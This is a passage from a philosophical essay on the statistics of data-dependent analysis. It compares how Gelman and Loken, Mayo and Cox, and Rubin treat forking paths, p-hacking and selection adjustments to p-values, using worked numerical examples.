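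Gelman agrees that the function is unknown. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman write that no one can be sure what researchers would have done with different data, "given the lack of working time machines". They describe the garden of forking paths as an informal model of how people work when they have no preregistered plan, and they include themselves.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a corrected p-value. Even if we knew that a researcher had two independent tests to choose from, the overall error rate could be anything from 0.25 percent, if they always picked the less significant test, to 9.75 percent, if they always picked the more significant one. But this uncertainty does not justify the uncorrected p-value, because someone who reports p = 0.03 on the unconditional reading is also making a claim about what they would have done with other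 data.

Gelman and Loken therefore put the burden of proof on researchers who insist that they would have run the same analysis whatever the data, and they give three reasons for doubting them. If the researchers had a complete plan, they could have preregistered it. Others in the same field, working on similar questions, made different choices. And the stated hypothesis is usually too vague to single out one test.

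The first reason is weak for studies from 2013, when few psychologists preregistered anything. The second shows that alternatives existed, but not that these researchers would have used them. The third is the strongest, and another of their cases gives direct evidence for it. Michael Petersen and colleagues reported that the link between men's upper-body strength and their opposition to economic redistribution depended on their socioeconomic status. In a supplement, they disclosed that this result was not significant in their American sample when they used the full Danish questionnaire, but became significant after they removed two items that correlated poorly with the rest. The poor correlation may have been a good reason to remove the items, but they found that reason in the data.

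Rubin thinks the objection has less force against result-neutral rules such as "take logs if the scores are skewed", because a researcher can allow for both possible tests by testing at 0.025 instead of 0.05. Someone might reply that the researcher could also have used a different threshold for skewness. Rubin answers that a study with a different threshold would not be an exact replication, so it does not belong in the long run. This works if the researcher really had a rule. But someone who looked at one set of skewed scores and took logs may never have thought about where the threshold was, and a single decision is compatible with many rules. (Rubin later took the view that the error rate should refer only to the test the researcher reports, which avoids the question.)

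In more recent statements of the argument, Gelman asks for less evidence about the alternatives. Brown and Gelman (2026), in *This is the reason for external replication*, criticize an experiment on whether bruises heal faster when people think more time has passed. The experimenters, like Tracy and Beall, had taken an earlier critique to suggest that they tested many factors and reported the significant ones. Brown and Gelman deny that the critique meant this and say it is enough that researchers made their decisions after looking at the data. But a researcher can look at the data and still do what they would have done anyway, so making decisions after looking is a good reason to distrust a p-value but does not establish that it is wrong.

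### Intentions, and where to stop counting

Some of Gelman's readers thought he was psychoanalyzing the researchers he criticized. One complained that Tracy and Beall could not defend themselves against a "Freudian claim" about their unconscious choices. Another answered that forking paths have nothing to do with what a researcher is thinking. Gelman wrote that he did not care whether the choices were conscious, because a p-value depends on what would have happened with different data.

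This is a fair answer to the complaint about motives, because a computer program that takes logs only when the data are skewed has forking paths but no intentions. The answer does not address the more basic worry that analyses nobody ran should not affect the strength of the evidence. Suppose two researchers collect identical data, run the same test and get p = 0.03. One wrote down the test beforehand, while the other would have switched to a different test if the data had looked different. According to Gelman and Loken, only the first can take 0.03 at face value, even though both have the same data.

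Gelman and Loken admit that this is "somewhat paradoxical" but attribute the paradox to the p-value itself. Every p-value depends on results that did not occur, so in their view anyone who accepts p-values has to accept questions about what the researcher would have done with those results. They describe averaging over all the paths as the fundamental principle behind statistical significance.

Accepting p-values commits us to counting some results that did not occur, but it doesn't settle which ones. In Cox's example, a coin toss decides which of two scales is used for a measurement. Cox used p-values but still refused to average over the scale that the coin did not select. A better argument for Gelman and Loken's position is that the coin toss does not depend on the data, whereas a researcher who sees an effect among men and then tests men has chosen the test because of the effect.

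Another commenter said that the criticism applies to almost every study of real data. Gelman and Loken considered the same objection in the 2014 article and answered, "In some sense, yes." They defended their choice of examples by saying that these papers relied heavily on p-values and either had little theory behind them or reported implausibly large effects from relatively small samples. These are good reasons to doubt the papers, but they mostly suggest that the hypotheses were unlikely or the measurements noisy, and they would apply even to a researcher who had fixed every detail in advance.

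Some people in the field also thought the choice of examples looked selective. *Monkey butts, menstrual cycles, sex, and the color pink* (2015), a blog post by a former student of two of Petersen's co-authors, describes a first impression that Gelman was using a few questionable papers to discredit evolutionary psychology. Gelman accepted a related criticism from a reader, Russ Lyons, that the examples were rather silly, and said that more important ones, such as research on early childhood programs or air pollution, would have made the article stronger.

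If unperformed analyses count, it is also unclear which ones to include. Gelman and Loken include other outcomes, other subgroups, pooled samples and even a third sample that nobody collected. By the same reasoning, one could include the other studies that the laboratory would have run if this one had failed. They do suggest a boundary when they describe the relevant choices as those corresponding to "a single research hypothesis", which would exclude an unrelated study of memory but include a test of red shirts alone.

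However, the boundary is only as clear as the hypothesis. "Fertile women wear more red or pink" allows a few tests, while "fertility affects how women present themselves" allows a great many, including Gelman's white and gray shirts. Gelman and Loken imagine Beall and Tracy replying that if only pink had shown an effect, they would have written a different paper with a different title, as they should. Gelman and Loken sympathize with this reply, but say that a researcher who gives it can no longer claim that a result this extreme would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. But if the other paper would have made a different claim, it is debatable whether a false positive for that claim should count against this one. Rubin, writing in 2017, counts only multiple tests of the same individual hypothesis. Gelman and Loken give no rule for deciding which tests count, and they do not need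 an exact rule because they do not want to calculate a corrected p-value.

### What Gelman recommends instead

Gelman would rather not calculate p-values. In *Why the garden-of-forking-paths criticism of p-values...* (2016), he explains why he still argues that other people's are wrong. If a paper reports nine studies, each significant at the 5 percent level, its defenders can say that this would happen by chance only once in 20⁹ attempts. Forking paths explain how it could happen much more often. Mayo complained in the comments that critics distrust p-values except when using them to argue that p-values cannot be trusted, but it is consistent to distrust p-values and still show that an argument based on them fails by its own standards.

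He does not want to repair p-values with a stricter cutoff, either. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018), he recommends presenting all the relevant comparisons, ideally in a *multilevel model*, which estimates many related effects together and uses the whole set to adjust each one. Gelman noted in *In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper* (2014) that he had co-written a 2012 article on why researchers usually need not worry about multiple comparisons, and now spent much of his time worrying about them. The two positions are consistent because the 2012 article assumes that researchers will use a multilevel model.

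Suppose a researcher estimates how much ovulation changes support for Romney in ten separate groups of women. Each estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points, and the true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5. In the simplest multilevel model, the researcher multiplies each estimate by

5² / (5² + 10²) = 0.2.

The multilevel model shrinks an estimate of 20 points in one group, which would be significant on its own, to 4 points, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. A standard correction for ten tests would leave the estimate at 20 points and widen its 95 percent interval from about ±20 to ±28. The estimate is no longer significant under either method, but only the multilevel model also corrects the exaggerated effect size.

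The researcher has to estimate how much the true effects vary, and Gelman and Loken acknowledge that the answer can depend heavily on assumptions when there are few comparisons. The method also suits comparisons across groups better than choices among exclusion rules, because effects in ten groups of women are ten different quantities, while ten rules for excluding participants give ten estimates of much the same quantity from much the same data.

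For such choices, researchers can run every reasonable version and display the results, which Steegen and colleagues called a *multiverse analysis*. But someone has to decide which versions are reasonable. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that ran many analyses of the same data on teenagers' use of technology. One concluded that any link with well-being was small, and the other found a substantial negative link between social media use and well-being among girls. The question of which analyses to count remains, although readers can at least see what each team included.

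Gelman objects to choosing a single path and trusting its p-value, not to exploring the data. In his 2024 post he calls forking paths "a good thing", and a commenter on the 2018 post gives an example of why. While classifying tumours, the commenter found a strong effect that nobody would have planned to test for, that of the day of the week of the biopsy. Laboratory staff processed most samples the next day, but those from Friday stayed in the freezer until Monday.

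When new data are easy to collect, Gelman and Loken suggest exploring one sample and then repeating the study with a fixed analysis. They cite Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl, who found that political extremists were more likely to perceive shades of gray as black or white. The result was large and statistically significant. Before publishing, the three repeated the study with a new sample large enough to have a 99 percent chance of a significant result if their first estimate was right, and got a p-value of 0.59.

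## Mayo and Cox on when selection changes what a p-value means

Gelman and Loken consider a p-value suspect if different data could have led to a different test. Under Mayo and Cox's narrower condition, a researcher should adjust the p-value only if the way the test was chosen made a true null hypothesis likely to look false. Their 2006 paper, republished in 2010, applies this condition to six kinds of data-dependent testing.

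### Severity and the frequentist principle of evidence

One reason to reject a null hypothesis when p is low is that anyone who follows this policy will seldom reject true hypotheses in the long run. Mayo and Cox call this the behavioristic argument and think it does not address what scientists usually want to know. They compare a significance test to weighing. Suppose someone weighs themselves on several well-calibrated scales at the start and end of a month, and none registers a change, so they conclude that they have not gained weight. This conclusion is reasonable because the scales would very probably have registered a gain if there had been one, not because people who reason this way are rarely wrong.

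Mayo and Cox turn this into a *frequentist principle of evidence*, or FEV, with two parts. First, data are strong evidence against H₀ if and only if a less discordant result would have been highly probable if H₀ were true. A p-value of 0.03 meets this condition, because 97 percent of results would be less discordant if H₀ were true. Second, a p-value that is not small is evidence against a given difference from H₀ only if a difference that large would probably have produced a smaller p-value.

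Cox's two scales show why the second part is needed. A reading of 5 grams on the imprecise scale (standard deviation 10) and a reading of 0.5 grams on the precise one (standard deviation 1) both give p = 0.31. If the true excess were 10 grams, the imprecise scale would read above 5 only 69 percent of the time, while the precise scale would almost certainly read above 0.5. The reading of 0.5 is therefore good evidence that the excess is less than 10 grams, but the reading of 5 is not.

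These percentages measure what Mayo calls *severity*. In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, Mayo (2008) says that a hypothesis passes a severe test if the data fit it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. Severity resembles power, but it depends on the result the researcher got rather than on a cutoff chosen beforehand. Severity is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. In Mayo's wider philosophy, *error statistics*, error rates matter in science because they show how well a test could have detected a mistake in the case at hand.

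However, "with high probability" and a p-value both refer to a set of possible outcomes, and neither definition specifies which set to use. For instance, a reading of 14 grams on the imprecise scale counts as stronger evidence when the probability is calculated over the whole experiment than when it is calculated for that scale alone. Mayo and Cox require the calculation to be "as relevant as feasible to the case in hand". They add that the difficulties of choosing the right distribution seem more technical than conceptual, and leave them aside. People disagree about this choice, so much depends on how Mayo and Cox handle particular cases.

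### Two questions and six examples

Before adjusting for selection, Mayo and Cox would have a researcher decide whether the aim is to control errors over many applications or to assess this particular evidence, and which series of repetitions is relevant. To decide which repetitions are relevant, the researcher has to identify the mistake that could make the inference wrong and work out whether the test could have revealed it.

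| Example | Do Mayo and Cox adjust? |
|---|---|
| 1. Run 20 independent tests and report only the smallest p-value | Yes |
| 2. Search a DNA database until someone matches a sample from a crime | No |
| 3. Test thousands of genes for a link with a disease | Yes, mainly to limit the number of false leads |
| 4. Change the form of the analysis after inspecting the data | Only if statistical significance guided the change |
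| 5. Let a procedure select the explanatory variables, then test them | Yes, but the correction may be hard to work out |
| 6. Notice a completely unexpected pattern and test it | Perhaps, but there may be no way to calculate the correction |

The first question matters most for the genes. A laboratory that screens thousands of genes wants a list worth following up, and Mayo and Cox say the main reason to adjust is to avoid "too much noise in the network". The usual tool is the *false discovery rate*, the expected proportion of true null hypotheses among those rejected.

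In *Tour III Auditing*, a chapter of a book on severe testing, Mayo (2018) gives an example from Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, who introduced the method of controlling the false discovery rate. A trial of a heart treatment involved 15 tests. The four smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095, and the fourth concerned deaths. The Bonferroni correction, which limits the familywise error rate, divides 0.05 by the number of tests to give a cutoff of 0.0033, so only the first three results pass. To hold the false discovery rate at 5 percent, Benjamini and Hochberg compare the fourth smallest p-value with 4 × 0.05/15, or 0.0133, so the result for deaths passes too. Whether the trial established a reduction in deaths therefore depends on which error rate the researchers wanted to control.

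### Hunting for a significant result

Mayo illustrates Example 1 with a comparison of breast-fed and bottle-fed children on 20 outcomes, such as diabetes, blood pressure and psychological problems. The researcher finds a p-value of about 0.05 for psychological problems, the thirteenth outcome, and ignores the rest. Because a search through 20 outcomes has a 0.64 chance of turning up at least one such result even if there are no real effects, Mayo gives the claim that the difference is real a severity of only 0.36.

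A search can still provide evidence after adjustment. If the smallest of 20 p-values is 0.001, substituting it for 0.05 in the familywise formula gives an adjusted p-value of 0.02, which is still significant. Several significant results can also provide evidence together, since four or more out of 20 would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time.

The same 64 percent applies to a researcher who looks over 20 differences and tests only one that seems large enough. *Tour III Auditing* quotes the sociologist Hanan Selvin, who made this point in 1957, long before Gelman and Loken.

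Even the ordinary two-sided test contains a correction of this kind. Suppose a new drug might lengthen or shorten patients' lives. The trial favours the drug, and a test in that direction gives p = 0.03. Researchers normally double this to 0.06, which Mayo and Cox describe as allowing for a selection effect. The doubling accounts for the test in the other direction that the researcher would have run if patients on the drug had done worse. Anyone who thinks unperformed tests can never affect a p-value has to explain why this routine adjustment is a mistake.

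The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman objects to adjusting for searches because the calculation assumes that none of the outcomes is related to the treatment, which he finds untenable. *Tour III Auditing* replies that nobody has to believe this assumption. Its purpose is to show how easily the method would produce an impressive result if there were nothing to find. This is a good reason to distrust the unadjusted p-value, but it does not make 0.64 the right figure for every search. Real outcomes are also rarely independent. Mayo takes a similar view. She attaches little weight to any particular adjustment and says it may be enough to note that the nominal p-value is spurious.

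The same chapter describes a study of infant care in which the researcher did count all his tests. William Sewell tested whether breast-feeding, gradual weaning and other practices that Freudians recommended improved children's personalities. Of 460 tests, 18 were significant at the 5 percent level, 11 of them in the direction the Freudians expected. Chance alone would have produced about 23 significant results. Sewell concluded that the results cast serious doubt on the Freudian claims. Someone who reported only the 11 favourable results could have presented the same data as support for those claims.

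### Many questions, or one search

Mayo and Cox contrast the hunt with a factorial experiment, which varies several factors at once to study each one. A farm trial might vary fertilizer, irrigation and seed type and test all three effects. Mayo and Cox call it "in a sense a technical accident" that one set of data is used for all the questions. Each p-value relates to a separate question and needs no adjustment, unless someone discards most of the questions and concentrates on those with the smallest p-values.

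This seems right for the farmer who wants to know whether irrigation helps, whatever the experiment shows about seeds. But it means that the same p-value can need adjustment for one purpose and not for another. Suppose an experiment tests 20 factors and the report gives all 20 p-values. A reader who came to find out about factor 13 can take its p-value of 0.05 at face value. Another reader might pick out factor 13 only because it has the smallest p-value in the list, and would then need to adjust for having searched all 20. Full reporting lets readers make this adjustment, but they can still be misled if they don't make it.

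Mayo and Cox would not adjust for selection in the DNA search, although it looks like another hunt. The police compare a sample from a crime with the people in a database, one at a time, and stop at the first match. Mayo and Cox assume that the test hardly ever matches an innocent person or misses a guilty one. They give two reasons for not adjusting. First, the researcher in Example 1 might announce an effect where there is none, but somebody certainly left the DNA. Second, each non-match virtually rules someone out, which slightly strengthens the case against everyone who remains, whereas nineteen insignificant results don't strengthen the evidence for the twentieth effect. Mayo and Cox compare the search to the repeated failure of Newtonian explanations for Mercury's orbit, which made the exact prediction from Einstein's theory more impressive.

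The statistician Philip Dawid proposed testing whether people's intuitions are Bayesian or frequentist with an extreme case in which the database covers the whole population. *Tour III Auditing* replies that a frequentist need not consider everyone else's failure to match poor evidence against Sam. If someone in the population must be the source, excluding everyone except Sam is about as strong as evidence gets.

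Ordinary databases are less complete, and the size of the search can then matter considerably. Suppose the test matches one innocent person in a million, and the culprit is somewhere in a database of 100,000. A search that stops at the first match will produce a false match about 5 percent of the time, because on average it checks about 50,000 innocent people before reaching the culprit. If the culprit is not in the database, the chance of a false match is about 9.5 percent. With a false-match rate of one in a billion, the 5 percent falls to about 1 in 20,000. So Mayo and Cox are right that the search is not like Example 1, but "no adjustment" is safe only if false matches are very rare compared with the number of people searched. They say that the error rates could be calculated for a specified search, but they don't calculate them.

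### Changing the analysis after seeing the data

Example 4 is the closest to the self-esteem study. A researcher plans a regression of y on x, inspects the data and uses log y and log x instead. If the researcher tried both versions and kept the more significant one, Mayo and Cox want an adjustment, although they admit its size may be hard to determine. They compare this researcher to the Texas marksman, who fires at a wall and then draws a bull's-eye around the holes, so his score doesn't reflect an ability to hit a fixed target.

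Mayo and Cox see no need for an adjustment if the researcher took logs because this made the relationship closer to a straight line, or made the scatter around the line more even. They think the change makes the p-value more trustworthy, because its formula assumes a straight line and even scatter. They also sketch a mathematical justification. The quantity governing the choice of scale can be *orthogonal* to the one under test, which roughly means that errors in estimating one are unrelated to errors in estimating the other.

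By this reasoning, the self-esteem researcher can probably report p = 0.03 without adjusting it, even though less skewed scores would have led to a different test.

Mayo and Cox's wording could be clearer. They distinguish the cases by what "guided" the choice, which could mean either the researcher's reason or the actual relationship between the choice and the result, and these can differ. In Gelman's example of the joke answer, the reason for excluding the participant has nothing to do with significance. But if the researcher scrutinises only participants whose scores contradict the theory, the exclusions will tend to favour the theory, which is a concern under FEV whatever the researcher intended. The distinction works better if it is based on how the choice and the result vary together.

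Examples 5 and 6 are harder because the alternatives may be impossible to identify. When a complicated procedure selects explanatory variables, Mayo and Cox suggest reporting every reasonably simple model that is consistent with the data, as Cox and Joyce Snell had proposed in 1974. This avoids correcting for the choice of one model, although finding all the models may take a lot of computing.

Mayo and Cox say that a totally unexpected effect, such as a link between a tumour's appearance and the day of its biopsy, raises "major problems". A very low p-value is hard to interpret because the researcher would presumably have noticed many other surprising patterns had they appeared, and nobody can realistically list them. If new data are easy to get, as in many laboratory sciences, Mayo and Cox consider an independent replication virtually obligatory. Otherwise, they say the researcher should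 look for other relevant data. They also warn against dismissing unexpected findings altogether.

### Marsha's desk

The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober doubted that severity could separate good uses of data from bad ones. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), they suggested instead that fitting a theory to known data is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means treating noise as a real pattern.

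Their counterexample, which Mayo quotes, is Marsha, who measures her desk. The tape reads 150 centimetres, and she concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres long. She took this hypothesis from the data and also uses the data to support it, yet nobody would object, because she is good with a tape measure. So a satisfactory criterion has to allow Marsha's inference and rule out the hunt through 20 outcomes.

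Hitchcock and Sober saw two ways to interpret the requirement that a false hypothesis would probably have fitted worse.

Under what they call the rigid interpretation, the hypothesis stays fixed. If the desk were not between 149 and 151 centimetres, Marsha's tape would probably not have read 150, so her conclusion passes. But the claim about psychological problems also passes, because that one outcome would have been significant by chance only 5 percent of the time.

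On the non-rigid interpretation, we ask how well the data would have fitted whatever hypothesis the researcher ended up with. That makes the hunt look bad, but it also makes Marsha's measurement look bad. If the desk had been 200 centimetres long, she would have concluded that it was about 200, and the data would have fitted that conclusion just as well.

Mayo calls this a false dilemma. A good measurement should lead to different conclusions about different desks, so Marsha can't be faulted for using one that would. The relevant question is how often a procedure leads to a false conclusion. Marsha's rarely does, but the hunt does 64 percent of the time if there are no real effects. A 95 percent confidence interval resembles Marsha's procedure, because it depends on the data but still misses the true value only 5 percent of the time. But if the researcher keeps collecting data until the interval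 excludes zero, that error rate no longer holds, because the interval will eventually exclude zero even if the true value is zero.

This answers the objection as stated, but Mayo also offers a version of the requirement for a specific conclusion, which says the procedure should be unlikely to lead to that conclusion if it is false. The two versions give the same answer for Marsha's desk but not for the hunt. If there are no real effects, the search is equally likely to settle on any of the 20 outcomes, so it ends with a significant result for psychological problems only 0.64/20, or 3.2 percent, of the time. Under the specific version, the claim therefore passes with a severity of about 0.97.

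Mayo uses the general version for the hunt because judging one hypothesis requires considering the others that the same search could have produced. To the complaint that this changes the definition, Mayo replies that only the calculation has changed, because a search has a different capacity to avoid error than a single planned test. But the definition does not settle which calculation to use, so Mayo has to add that the mistake to worry about is treating any chance difference as real, not just this one.

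We can get the same figure without counting mistakes about other outcomes if we look only at the samples in which psychological problems have the smallest of the 20 p-values. In the other samples, the researcher would have reported a different outcome. If there are no real effects, the p-value for psychological problems is at or below 0.05 in 64 percent of the samples where it is the smallest. This percentage is the selection-conditional error rate for the hypothesis about psychological problems.

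### How conditioning fits in

Mayo and Cox's second joint paper (2010) defends conditioning. In *Sir David Cox's Statistical Philosophy and Its Relevance to Today's Statistical Controversies*, Mayo (2023) recalls hesitating when Cox proposed including the subject. The defense can look like a reversal, because conditioning removes from the reference set the scale that the coin did not pick, while adjusting for a hunt adds the outcomes that the researcher did not report.

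Cox and Mayo (2010) consider averaging the p-values that the two instruments would give for the same measurement. With Cox's scales, a reading of 3 grams has a p-value of 0.001 on the precise scale and 0.38 on the imprecise one, which average to 0.19. They object, in a passage Mayo quotes in *67 Years of Cox's (1958) Chestnut* (2025), that a researcher lucky enough to get the precise instrument would be giving up information to rescue one who was not. They write that this "makes no sense" for interpreting the data at hand.

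In the 2023 talk, Mayo traces both moves to two demands in Cox's 2006 book on the principles of inference. The first is that a method is "fatally flawed" if it would mostly mislead people in repeated use. The second is that the imagined repetitions should be relevant to the specific data, "often taking due account of how the data were obtained". Unadjusted hunting can violate the first demand, and averaging over the two scales violates the second. *67 Years of Cox’s (1958) Chestnut*, which reprints a passage from Mayo's 2018 book, adds that conditioning does not mean considering only the observed data. Considering only the observed data would eliminate error probabilities and severity.

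But "how the data were obtained" applies to both the coin toss and the hunt, so the phrase alone cannot explain why the alternatives count in one case and not in the other. The selection-conditional rate explains the difference better. The table below assumes that the null hypotheses are true and that each test has a nominal level of 5 percent.

| Case | Samples that would have led to this test | How often the test rejects among them |
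|---|---|---|
| Two scales | The coin picked the imprecise scale | 5% |
| Factorial experiment | All samples, because the researcher planned the test | 5% |
| Logs of skewed scores | The scores were skewed | 5%, if skewness is unrelated to the result |
| One-sided test in the direction of the data | The patients on the drug did better | 10% |
| Hunt through 20 outcomes | This outcome had the smallest p-value | 64% |

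These rates agree with Mayo and Cox in every case, although Mayo and Cox base their own explanation on which mistakes a test could have revealed. We know from the coin toss which scale we have, and if we consider only that scale, we have an ordinary 5 percent test. If we know that an outcome had the smallest of 20 p-values, we also know that its test was likely to be significant even if there were no real effect. Someone who conditions on the scale and adjusts for the hunt is therefore using information about the test in both cases.

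The DNA search does not fit, because it names someone only if they match. Among searches that end by naming a particular innocent person, the test has therefore gone wrong every time. A match is still evidence, because an innocent person would very rarely match and somebody must have left the DNA. The rate of significant results for the hunt also depends on how we describe the hunt. If the researcher would have published nothing unless the smallest p-value was below 0.05, then the rate is 100 percent among hunts that led to a publication.

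### Is relevance a usable criterion?

In *Error and Inference*, a review of the book that contains both joint papers, the statistician Christian Robert (2011) finds the section on the two instruments compelling and the principle "hardly objectionable". But Robert thinks the claim to objectivity is weaker because a researcher has to choose what to condition on. Robert also could not find a working principle in the second paper that leads to a single frequentist procedure in any but the simplest problems.

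Robert is right that no formula determines relevance. In the DNA search, Mayo and Cox use the background knowledge that there is a culprit, which is not part of the error rate for any single comparison. In the factorial experiment, they rely on the questions being distinct. If someone insisted that 20 health outcomes were 20 distinct questions about breast-feeding, Mayo and Cox would reply that the researcher reported only one and chose it for its p-value. But if the researcher had reported all 20 and then built a theory on the one with the smallest p-value, the two sides could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to report 0.05 or 0.64.

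However, the relevance criterion does more than restate verdicts that Mayo and Cox had already reached. Once people agree on which mistake to avoid and how the researcher chose the test, they can calculate how often that mistake would happen. The answer can be surprising, as in the DNA search. It can also show that a test chosen after looking at the data is acceptable, which a ban on data-dependent analysis would rule out. The criterion is therefore most useful when the selection rule is known, and least useful when people disagree about what the researcher is claiming to have found.

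Like Gelman and Loken, Mayo puts the burden on the researcher when nobody knows the rule. *Tour III Auditing* counts a selection effect as a problem if it lowers severity, changes it without the researcher saying so, or makes it impossible to assess. If nobody can calculate the error probabilities even approximately, severity is low by definition. Mayo does let the researcher use other knowledge to argue that they avoided the mistake in this case.

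This is stricter in practice than Mayo and Cox's treatment of Example 4 suggests. They say why the researcher took logs, so the reader can see that no adjustment is necessary. A journal reader usually cannot tell this researcher from one who ran the analysis with and without logs and kept the better result. The self-esteem researcher may therefore be entitled to report p = 0.03 but still have to show, from a plan, a record of the analysis or the results on raw scores, that skewness was the reason for transforming the scores.

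## Rubin's case for the error rate of the reported test

If Rubin is right, the self-esteem researcher does not have to show why they took logs. Rubin argues in his recent work that the error rate for p = 0.03 depends only on the claim the researcher reports. The rate would still be 5 percent if the researcher had first run the t test on raw scores, disliked the result and hidden it. This view, which Rubin did not always hold, goes much further than Mayo and Cox's defence of some data-dependent tests.

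### How the position changed

In 2017, Rubin thought forking paths seriously threatened significance testing as Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had developed it. In their approach, α is an error rate over a long run of exact replications, and Rubin at that time included the tests on both logged and raw scores in that long run. Fisher treated a p-value as evidence from the sample at hand, so Rubin suggested that someone who followed Fisher could count the tests they ran and ignore those they would have run on other samples.

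This argument was too hasty. Fisher's p-values also depend on results that did not occur, and he had to choose which of those to include. In his analysis of data on criminals' twins, he did so by holding the totals fixed. Giving up the long run changes how a researcher interprets the result, but the researcher must still choose the reference set, meaning the possible results used to calculate the p-value.

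Rubin was also stricter about p-hacking in 2017 than he is now. He described a researcher who tests for a gender difference in self-esteem with and without outliers, transformations and control variables, then reports only the version that gives a significant result. He regarded these as repeated tests of the same hypothesis, and concluded that they inflate the Type I error rate by an unknown amount that no adjustment can correct.

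Rubin (2021), in *When to adjust alpha during multiple testing*, focused on what the researcher claims. A claim that at least one of several effects exists needs a different error rate from a claim about one particular effect. In a companion article from the same year, Rubin repeated the underlying principle that researchers need not worry about "erroneous answers to questions that they are not asking".

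By 2024, Rubin had applied the principle to forking paths. He argued that followers of Neyman and Pearson didn't have to adjust α or change their philosophy, because they could define the long run as repetitions of the chosen test. He extended this to p-hacking and to *optional stopping*, adding participants and retesting until the result is significant. If a researcher's result isn't significant with 270, 280 or 290 participants but is with 300, Rubin's long run consists entirely of samples of 300. He compares this to throwing a 20-sided die until it shows an 8. The last throw had a 5 percent chance of showing an 8, however many throws came before it.

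In 2026, Rubin named this the *formal inference approach* and contrasted it with Mayo's error statistics. He accepts that p-hacking inflates error rates as Mayo defines them, but denies that everyone has to define them that way. The contrast rests partly on Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery, where people come up with hypotheses, and the context of justification, where they defend them. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but other chemists will judge it by the evidence. Rubin thinks p-hacking belongs to discovery, as the dream does. Mayo disagrees, because searching for significant results affects how easily a false hypothesis could have passed the test.

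### Three kinds of inference

Under the formal inference approach, we count the tests that the researcher's claim relies on and calculate the error rate from those. Suppose a study compares women's and men's attitudes to abortion, the environment and the death penalty, testing each difference at the 0.05 level.

| Kind of inference | Claim | Results needed | Type I error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Women and men differ on abortion | The abortion test is significant | 5% |
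| Union-intersection | They differ on at least one of the three issues | Any of the three tests is significant | 14.3%, if the tests are independent |
| Intersection-union | They differ on all three issues | All three tests are significant | At most 5% |

The names come from set theory. In a *union-intersection* inference, the alternative hypothesis is a union (a difference on abortion or the environment or the death penalty) and the null hypothesis is an intersection (no difference on any of them). In an *intersection-union* inference, the alternative is an intersection (a difference on all three) and the null is a union (no difference on at least one). Its error rate is usually far below 5 percent, because three independent tests of true null hypotheses would all be significant only about once in 8,000 studies. It approaches 5 percent if one difference does not exist and the other two are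 so large that the tests are sure to detect them.

In Rubin's 2024 version of this example, the three p-values are 0.011, 0.979 and 0.150, and the researcher concludes that women have "significantly more left-wing attitudes". This is a union-intersection inference, since one significant result out of three was enough to support the conclusion. Without a correction, its error rate is above 5 percent, but readers can see all three tests and apply a Bonferroni correction themselves, which lowers the cutoff to 0.017. The result for abortion, at 0.011, still passes. If the researcher instead claims only that women and men differ on abortion, Rubin thinks no correction is needed, even if the paper omits the other two tests.

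Rubin thinks most claims are of this individual kind. He cites a 2023 review by Miguel García-Pérez of 109 articles published in *Behavior Research Methods* and *Psychological Science* between 2021 and June 2022. Rubin reports that in every case of multiple testing, the researchers had tested several separate hypotheses once each. This is good evidence that psychologists rarely write "at least one of these effects exists", but it can't show how they chose which effects to write about, because the review didn't cover tests that researchers left out of their articles.

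In another of Rubin's examples, a researcher tests a joint hypothesis with 20 parts, using a cutoff of 0.0025 for each part to keep the overall error rate at 5 percent. The smallest p-value is 0.004, so nothing is significant. The researcher then drops ten parts and reports a joint hypothesis made up of the other ten, including the one with p = 0.004. The cutoff for ten parts is 0.005, so the result is now significant. Rubin says the error rate is still 5 percent, because it depends on the reported claim, which has only ten parts.

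If all 20 null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, a researcher who always cut the list to ten in this way would get a significant result in about 9.5 percent of samples. If they cut it to one, the figure would be 64 percent. Rubin's 5 percent is correct for someone who would have tested the same ten hypotheses in every sample, but this researcher picked them because one had a small p-value.

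### The outlier example

Rubin's main example in 2026 is a p-hacker who gets a p-value of 0.061, removes one outlier, gets 0.032, and reports only the second test. Rubin analyzes the case in two ways.

For an error statistician, the procedure consisted of two tests, either of which could have produced a publishable result. The relevant null hypothesis is that both individual null hypotheses are true, and the error rate is 1 − 0.95², or 0.098. For a formal inferentialist, the researcher made one claim based on one test, so the error rate is 0.05. Rubin adds that it makes no sense to call 0.098 an inflated version of 0.05, because they are error rates for different hypotheses. He compares this to saying that someone's height is inflated because their friend is taller.

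The figure of 0.098 assumes that the two tests are independent, but they share all but one of 328 participants. In an endnote, Rubin acknowledges that the formula gives only an upper bound when tests are positively correlated, and says he uses it for simplicity. If the two t values had a correlation of 0.98, the chance that at least one would be significant under the null hypothesis would be about 6 percent rather than 9.8 percent. Testing again without a single outlier therefore adds little to the error rate by itself.

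The main danger is that a p-hacker would have kept testing. In another sample the researcher might have needed ten attempts, and Rubin sees it as an advantage that his approach doesn't require anyone to guess the number. But no guess is needed only because the approach leaves out the other attempts, and a reader who suspects there were ten will not find the error rate for one very reassuring.

Cox and Mayo give Rubin less support here than his citations suggest. In 2024 he argued that researchers normally limit their inferences to the test they selected, citing Cox's paper on the two scales, Cox and Mayo's second joint paper and a 2014 paper by Mayo. The argument from the two scales covers only choices unrelated to the hypothesis. Mayo and Cox's regression example supports the self-esteem researcher but not the p-hacker, who removed the outlier because the p-value was disappointing.

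Rubin cites the same works in discussing a researcher who calculates 100 correlations and tests only the largest. If the correlations are independent and there are no real effects, that test will be significant 99.4 percent of the time. This case is almost the same as Mayo and Cox's first example of a result that needs adjusting, the smallest of 20 p-values.

Rubin is clearer about this in the 2026 article, where he treats Mayo and Cox as opponents. He quotes their objection that a researcher who lets the result influence the analysis is "altering the procedure giving rise to the *p*-value", and replies that changing how someone chooses a procedure does not change the procedure. In support, he cites Fisher's statement that the populations in significance tests are "exclusively the product of the statistician's imagination". This supports the view that the reference set is a choice, but it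 doesn't show that every choice is equally useful to a reader.

### The fallacy of division

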